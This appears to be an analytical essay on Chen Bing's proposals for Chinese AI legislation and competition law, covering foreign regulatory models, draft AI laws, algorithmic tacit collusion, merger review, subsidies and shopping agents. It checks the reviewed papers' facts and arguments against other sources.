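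Chen writes that developers cannot predict a model's results and that control and ability become harder to balance as AI grows more general, citing an article by Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten on existential risk from language models. But he proposes the same remedies one would use for a faulty chatbot.

The three goals match a Communist Party formula, which Chen and Chen quote from a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. They date the session to 31 October 2023, but it took place on 31 October 2018, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report shows. They had written 27 October 2023 in the preprints, and when a reviewer asked them to check the date, they corrected the day but not the year. The error weakens their argument a little, because they cite the session as one sign that the government responded promptly to AGI, but Xi Jinping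 called for "secure, reliable, and controllable" AI four years before ChatGPT appeared.

The Politburo did not hold its next session on AI until April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi repeated the formula and called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and faster lawmaking. Emergency response is a useful addition to Chen's scheme, which assumes that the provider can always correct a fault by ordinary means.

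### Three foreign models and a middle course

Chen regards the European Union as a strict regulator of AI. Its AI Act sorts systems by risk, bans the most dangerous and closely regulates those it classes as high-risk. He worries about the cost to companies, but he also complains that many providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion directive that would have helped people harmed by AI prove their claims.

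Chen Bing uses the United States as his example of a permissive approach. He describes its federal documents as guidance without binding force, which leaves safety largely to companies and local rules. Chen and Chen noticed a turn towards intervention in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Britain's 2023 white paper set out principles without new legal duties. Chen likes the flexibility but thinks the scope is unclear and that judging risk case by case could be unworkable or very expensive. The government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but did not introduce a bill for them in 2024 or 2025.

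Chen expected the strict and permissive models to move towards each other. The withdrawal of the directive fits that forecast, but the revocation of the order made the permissive model more permissive. He proposes a middle course, with safety as the "bottom line" and innovation as the "main line". This rules out relying entirely on voluntary principles, but it doesn't specify how much innovation a legislator should give up for a given gain in safety.

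### What he wants from an AI law

Neither paper contains a text or timetable for a general AI law. Chen wants legislation to be "modest", gradual and based on clear information and sufficient evidence, but also timely enough to prevent large-scale or irreversible damage. These demands conflict when there is no clear evidence of a danger until disaster happens. One answer would be to require less evidence where the possible harm is irreversible, but Chen leaves the conflict for future legal scholars to resolve.

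Chen and Chen are more enthusiastic. They note that the State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its 2023 work plan, and they treat a March 2024 draft as part of the basic regulatory framework. Academics wrote that draft, which is available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* compares a draft by scholars at China University of Political Science and Law with a rival draft led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Neither has legal effect. The first takes a risk-based approach, with closer governance of advanced systems and fuller rules on liability. The second would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities.

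The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), as revised in April, lists 34 bills for first or continued review, none of them an AI law. The "healthy development" of AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which officials should research and draft for the committee to take up when circumstances allow.

The government sounds keener on a general AI law. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reports that the agenda includes faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised to speed up a "basic and comprehensive" law and legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI law. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement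 on establishing World AI* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee ratified an international cooperation agreement that week, on a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Provinces and cities are meanwhile writing their own rules, which Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents as preparation for national safety regulation. So in practice China is legislating gradually, as Chen recommends. The pace alone doesn't show whether officials are collecting evidence or disagree among themselves.

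### Inclusive and prudent regulation

Article 3 of the Interim Measures sets out the policy behind this restraint, calling for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, graded by category and risk. Besides the cost of compliance, Chen gives two reasons for regulating the industry lightly: Chinese generative AI lags behind, and China can govern AI independently only once it masters the core technology. He also suggests that enough computing power could greatly reduce the risks.

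The first reason was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By July 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot had released open models with around a trillion parameters, and an industry that can build such models needs less protection. The second reason is doubtful. More computing power may produce a model that makes fewer mistakes, but that model could also be more useful to criminals and harder to control, which is Chen's own worry about general AI.

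Chen and Chen originally said little about what prudence requires. After a reviewer complained that their passage on prudent regulation was really about monopoly, they added a "fault-tolerant mechanism" that would give developers a chance to correct failures. This is fair to a company whose chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, but it is much less suitable for the fatal accidents that Chen and Chen fear from AGI, because correction would come too late for the victims.

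The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) is more critical of the policy, arguing that the Interim Measures and local AI laws give the Chinese public little protection and mainly serve to signal support for growth and coordinate those who can speed it up. She warns that this leniency may leave regulation lagging behind the technology until accidents happen. The Measures do strictly control political content, but those controls mainly protect the state, and a company can satisfy them with a model that is unsafe in other ways. In arguing for restraint, Chen counts what regulation costs companies but gives no comparable estimate of the harm that delay might do to everyone else.

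Other Chinese scholars have tried to make the principle more definite. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境* (2025) starts from the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change once they are clear. The article builds inclusive and prudent regulation out of four mechanisms: clear duties, room for trial and error, public and industry participation, and review and supervision. Chen has versions of the last three in his sandbox, his user reporting channels and his checks on whether a correction has worked. He is weakest on clear duties. A regulator could reduce the lag that Zhang fears by announcing in advance which events, such as a serious accident or a failed safety test, would trigger stricter rules, but Chen names no such event.

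## Competition among makers of large models: his proposals of 2025 and 2026

In a June 2025 article in the *Journal of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics*, Chen and Dong Siyan apply competition law to general-purpose large models, which can serve many fields and on which other companies build products. They compare such a model to electricity, which took enormous investment to establish but which any factory could then use cheaply. They see a problem both in the few companies that control the resources needed to build a model and in the many that sell almost identical simple applications.

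### Three layers

The bottom layer of the industry is infrastructure, which means data and computing power. Chen and Dong's example of a data monopoly is Ningbo Senpu, an information company that had exclusive rights to sell a money broker's real-time data on bond trades. It set a minimum purchase of 700,000 yuan, made customers buy more than they needed and attached unreasonable terms. The Shanghai market regulator penalised it in what Chen and Dong call China's first antitrust case on financial data.

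The case did not involve AI training, but a company could use the same tactics with a newspaper archive or a hospital's scans. The case also counts against their later argument that existing law fits AI badly. Senpu's power came from contracts that officials could read, and the ordinary rules on abuse of dominance were enough to punish the company.

They note that Nvidia and the other leading suppliers have nearly 90 per cent of the world market for AI chips. Newcomers usually rent computing power from cloud companies, which could favour their own models. Wang Lei (2026), in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管*, cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60 per cent of the world's cloud market. Neither figure shows which Chinese company, if any, has power over the others.

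In the middle layer, where companies develop models, the risks include algorithmic collusion and unfair terms of access. A model's owner might charge small developers so much for its API that they cannot make a profit, or sign exclusive deals that keep others out. It might also release an open model, wait until developers depend on it and then close it. Large companies can also hoard talent through high pay and non-compete clauses.

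Here Chen and Dong list PyTorch and MindSpore among the main general-purpose models, next to Gemma and DeepSeek, but PyTorch and MindSpore are software frameworks that engineers use to build and train models. The difference matters for Chen and Dong's argument about access, because a developer can keep using its copy of PyTorch whatever the maintainers decide, while the owner of a closed model can cut off an API customer overnight. Open models fall in between, since a company that stops publishing new versions usually can't take back the old ones.

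The top layer consists of applications. A phone maker might preinstall its own AI assistant and give buyers no way to choose another. The other complaint about this layer is that most Chinese models share an architecture and similar training methods, so they differ little at basic tasks such as translation. This similarity usually helps customers, who can switch to the cheapest model, though it may disappoint investors. Chen and Dong consider this layer fairly competitive, with more unfair competition than monopoly. The regulator's work fits that view. The February 2026 *人工智能月刊* of the law firm Merits & Tree lists five model cases of unfair competition in AI that SAMR had published.

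### How programs can collude without an agreement

Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle and each lets a program set its price. When both prices are high, each shop earns 100 yuan a day.

1. Each program tries different prices and records the profit that follows, taking into account what its rival charged last.
2. One program cuts its price, wins customers from the other shop and earns 150 yuan that day.
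3. The rival's program finds that it does better by matching the cut. Each shop then earns only 60 yuan a day for two days, until prices recover.
4. Over the three days the cut has brought in 270 yuan, whereas the high price would have brought in 300. After many such trials the program learns to avoid price cuts.
5. The other program learns the same, and both keep their prices high.

This is tacit collusion. The programs exchange no messages, and their owners may never have met. Researchers have produced it in simulated markets with Q-learning, in which a program learns the long-run value of each action through trial and error. A 2026 essay on the business site Huxiu, *AI代理介入定价与筛选后竞争功能失灵并推高入场门槛*, points out that the collusion arose under particular conditions and is not evidence about real markets, where costs change and new sellers arrive.

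Chen and Dong also describe a second form, in which companies use software to pass each other sensitive information and fix prices. This is an ordinary cartel carried out with software. They argue that both forms are hard to detect because algorithms are opaque. With the kettles, though, the main difficulty is that even an official who understood every line of the code would find no agreement between the shops, and cartel law requires an agreement or some other concerted conduct.

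SAMR's draft guidance of August 2026 has the same limit. It would allow fines of up to 1 million yuan for executives who organise, approve or tolerate a monopoly agreement, according to Guangming Online's *事关垄断协议个人责任追责范围等 市场监管总局公开征求意见* (2026). The fines could apply to a manager who tolerated the cartel, but probably not to the owner of a program that had learned by itself.

The article offers no new rule for the harder case. It notes that China has not settled the liability of those who design algorithms, and contrasts this with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it says makes developers liable for anticompetitive logic. The GDPR protects personal data and contains no such rule. The article's one practical suggestion is to monitor markets in real time for prices that move together. This could help officials choose which markets to examine, but prices also move together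 when every seller's costs rise.

Collusion of this kind is also mostly a problem among shops that use AI, and the article gives no example of model makers coordinating their own prices.

### Why they think the law fits badly

Chen and Dong have three complaints about existing law. The first concerns market definition. The same model may write computer code, answer patients' questions and sort insurance claims, so it is hard to decide which products compete with it. A company may also draw its strength from an ecosystem, a set of linked businesses running from chips to applications, without dominating any one market.

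The second complaint is that a company that gives its models away may never reach the turnover thresholds for mergers. The third is that opacity makes it difficult to collect evidence or to order a company to disclose how its algorithm works.

Opacity matters less than they suggest. Preinstalled software, exclusive contracts and API prices leave ordinary evidence, and an authority doesn't need to know why a model chose a word to see that the model's owner charges one customer ten times as much as another. The complaint about ecosystems is stronger, because a cloud company with a modest share of several markets could still hurt a rival that has to buy computing, data and distribution from it.

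### What they would change

Chen and Dong turn to the EU's Digital Markets Act to avoid the problem of market definition, since the Act starts from a list of "core platform services", such as search engines and app stores. They suggest using the essential facilities doctrine in a similar way, to judge a model's dominance by what others need from it as well as by its market share.

This doesn't fit well with their description of the industry. The doctrine covers only inputs that rivals can't replace, and they have just complained that the leading Chinese models are nearly interchangeable. The doctrine is easier to apply to scarce chips or a unique set of medical records.

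They support the idea with a British precedent that they misdescribe. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) carried out a merger review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which asked whether Microsoft had gained a new degree of control over OpenAI. Chen and Dong say the CMA used essential facilities theory to examine computing power in the partnership, but computing power mattered because OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for it was a possible source of influence. The CMA closed the case on 5 March 2025, finding that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The journal received Chen and Dong's manuscript six days later, and the published article doesn't mention the outcome.

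They mention another British inquiry, into Microsoft's hiring of the core team of the start-up Inflection AI, only as an example of hoarding talent. It would have been a better precedent, because the CMA decided in September 2024 that the hiring and related arrangements counted as a merger, although it cleared the deal. A regulator that accepts this reasoning can review a deal in which one company hires another's team without acquiring the company itself.

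They want data concentration and control of computing infrastructure to become core criteria for reviewing mergers in general. The merging parties could raise an "innovation defence" by promising to open their core algorithms or APIs. For example, a cloud company buying a model maker might promise to keep the model available to rival clouds. But they warn earlier in the article that companies open models to attract developers and close them later. A promise would therefore need to last for a fixed period, cover new versions and limit the price. Otherwise, the company could keep its promise and still shut out its rivals.

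Chen and Dong also propose that Chinese authorities study the markets for data and computing power before receiving any complaint. Their model is the British investigation into "strategic market status", available since January 2025, which identifies firms with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. A finding of this status allows the CMA to impose rules on the firm, but Chen and Dong don't say what should follow from a Chinese study. The British system also faces the problem of boundaries. When the CMA gave Google this status in search in October 2025, it included the AI summaries that appear above the results but left out the Gemini assistant.

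They reject compulsory open-sourcing as a general rule because companies develop models for private gain and would have less reason to invest if they had to give the models away. They say a dominant maker should nevertheless "take the initiative" in accepting some public duties, such as opening its model or data, but they don't explain what happens if it declines.

The incentive argument is reasonable for a new model that cost billions to train. It is weaker for an old one, whose owner may already have recovered the cost. Their historical example also gives the argument only mixed support. They write that Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, lost much of its budget after the 1984 break-up. But a 1956 settlement had already made AT&T license its existing patents, mostly free of charge, and Bell Labs remained a great laboratory for decades because the telephone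 monopoly was still paying for it. Forced sharing may therefore do less harm when a company has another secure source of income, as several of the largest model makers do.

On industrial policy, the article criticises the government more than the companies. Local governments subsidise computing power on different terms, which can split the national market. By July 2024 China had 87 monitored AI computing centres, with an average rate of use of about 30 per cent. In the same sentence, Chen and Dong write that more than 25 per cent of capacity stood idle in some regions. If average use were only 30 per cent, a region with 25 per cent idle would be doing unusually well, so the two figures must measure different things. Even so, it's hard to defend building many more centres if use of the existing ones is anywhere near as low as 30 per cent.

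Chen and Dong don't explain how computing power can be both scarce enough to monopolise and largely unused. Perhaps the idle centres have the wrong chips or are too far from their customers. More subsidies for construction would solve neither problem. They want SAMR to review industrial policies jointly with the bodies that write them, and small companies and research institutes to help monitor the results. This would be a stronger check than the self-review that Chen and Zhao criticised in 2021.

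### Whether to act early

Chen and Dong think the industry is young and needs loose rather than restrictive supervision. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, start from the same facts about ecosystems but worry more about regulators acting too late. In their account, competition agencies failed to see how data and network effects would make Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft so powerful, and later fines and lawsuits didn't restore competition. They argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

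Their ideal market has several rivals in every layer and no company active in more than one. That is too strict, because a company that designs its own chips may be able to offer a cheaper model. But their point about timing is a serious problem for Chen and Dong, who also want prevention, because a market study that finds a growing bottleneck is of little use if the authority then waits until the company is dominant before acting.

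Wang Lei proposes another way to act early, by making large companies share the work of regulation. Each would set up an antitrust committee to review products before launch, write standard terms for access to its models and audit its algorithms for self-preferencing. Wang would check those terms for clauses like the one in Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The authority would respond to problems first with a reminder, then a formal interview, and finally an investigation and penalties.

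The argument is that companies know their systems better than officials do. But they also profit from the conduct they would have to report, and Wang calls them the only source of monopoly risk in generative AI. The threat of penalties might keep the committees honest, but only if outsiders could complain directly to the authority. Wang is more specific than Chen and Dong about what a rival could get. If a company unlawfully withheld essential training data, the authority could make it share the data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Chen and Dong explain the causes better, since local governments also distort this market.

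### Mergers in the 2026 columns

The 2025 article criticised the turnover thresholds but did not discuss SAMR's power to call in smaller deals, which is the subject of Chen's Yicai column of 12 July 2026. If SAMR calls in a deal that the parties have already completed, they have 120 days to notify it and must take steps to limit the harm. Chen says the first deal SAMR banned under this power was Wuhan Yongtong's purchase of the drug maker Shandong Huatai.

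His AI example is Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. The European Commission took up the deal in October 2024 at Italy's request, although it fell below the EU's thresholds, and approved it without conditions that December.

Chen wants SAMR to define what evidence is enough to call in a deal, such as the purchase of the only rival product or repeated purchases of similar start-ups. He would also set time limits, treat linked purchases within two years as one and consider the price. Price is a useful addition because a deal in which someone pays a billion yuan for a start-up with no revenue is probably worth examining, although the buyer may simply want the technology. His list leaves out deals like Inflection's, in which the buyer mainly hires the staff.

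Carrying out these proposals requires capable officials. In *经营者集中审查专项行动是促进监管能力提升的契机* (2026), Chen reports that Chinese authorities completed 706 merger reviews in 2025, 9.8 per cent more than the year before. Eight provincial-level governments now handle simple cases and some harder ones for SAMR. He proposes more training, outside experts and software to find companies evading review. Officials will need more skill if his own criteria become law, because judging whether a company's combined data would shut out rivals is much harder than checking its turnover.

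### Subsidies and free models

Chen is much stricter about online shopping. In *规范电商平台补贴的域外经验及对我国启示* (2026), he argues that long and heavy subsidies distort prices, drive out small platforms and shops, and leave the survivors with too little money to innovate. He therefore wants the law to define "predatory subsidy" by measurable triggers, such as subsidising one type of product for longer than a set period or selling below the market's average cost. He doesn't suggest a period. The cost test would also catch efficient companies. If the average cost is 10 yuan, a company whose own cost is 7 would fail the test by selling at 9, even though it makes a profit.

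Chen doesn't discuss whether this strictness fits his leniency towards AI companies. A free chatbot that loses money on every answer for three years would probably meet both of his tests. It could also cause the harm he describes, since a small developer can't easily charge for something that a large company gives away. Yet he and Dong wanted looser supervision for model makers and public money to support computing power.

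He could reply that AI is a younger industry and that cheap models help other companies to innovate. *智能经济治理体系亟待系统性革新* (2026), which he wrote with Wang Bingjiao, allows room for error in research and new business models but takes a firm line against monopoly. A free chatbot may be both a new business model and a way to build a monopoly, so this distinction doesn't settle how to treat one.

A better test would be whether the company could raise prices once its rivals had gone. That would be difficult with an open model, because other companies could keep offering it cheaply. It would be easier with a closed chatbot, especially if users had years of work stored in it. The test would also clear a shopping platform whose customers could leave at any time.

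### Agents that buy things

Chen's newest column, *域外人工智能应用发展布局新动向有何启示* (2026), appeared on 6 December and is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. His main example is Meta's Muse, which more than 10 million people set up in the six weeks after its North American launch in September. People use it most often for shopping, and Meta plans to take a commission on the purchases Muse arranges.

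He argues that an agent influences what people buy, from whom and at what price, whereas a search engine influences what they see. This creates a conflict of interest between the buyer and the agent's owner. Suppose one shop sells headphones for 480 yuan and pays the owner 2 per cent, while another sells them for 500 yuan and pays 8 per cent. The buyer saves 20 yuan at the first shop, but the owner earns about 30 yuan more if the buyer uses the second.

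Chen wants regulators to watch for agents that favour their owners' affiliates or discriminate against outside merchants. He also wants dominant operators to disclose in general terms how commercial interests affect recommendations, as search engines disclose paid results. But limiting this duty to dominant operators again requires defining the market, and he says in the same column that existing tools don't handle this well for agents. The buyer of the headphones also loses 20 yuan however small the agent's market share is. Disclosure works differently, too, when the agent completes the purchase itself, because nobody is looking at a list of results. Showing the user the commission and the cheaper offer before payment would be more useful.

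In the column, Chen also returns to ecosystems. Google and Microsoft now design chips as well as running clouds, models and office software, so a newcomer has to compete in several layers at once. Chen accepts that integration can be a sensible way to secure supplies and lower costs. For China, he proposes that public pools of computing power admit users without discrimination and that software for domestic chips use open standards. Compulsory access is easier to justify for these pools than for private models because the public has already paid for the computers.
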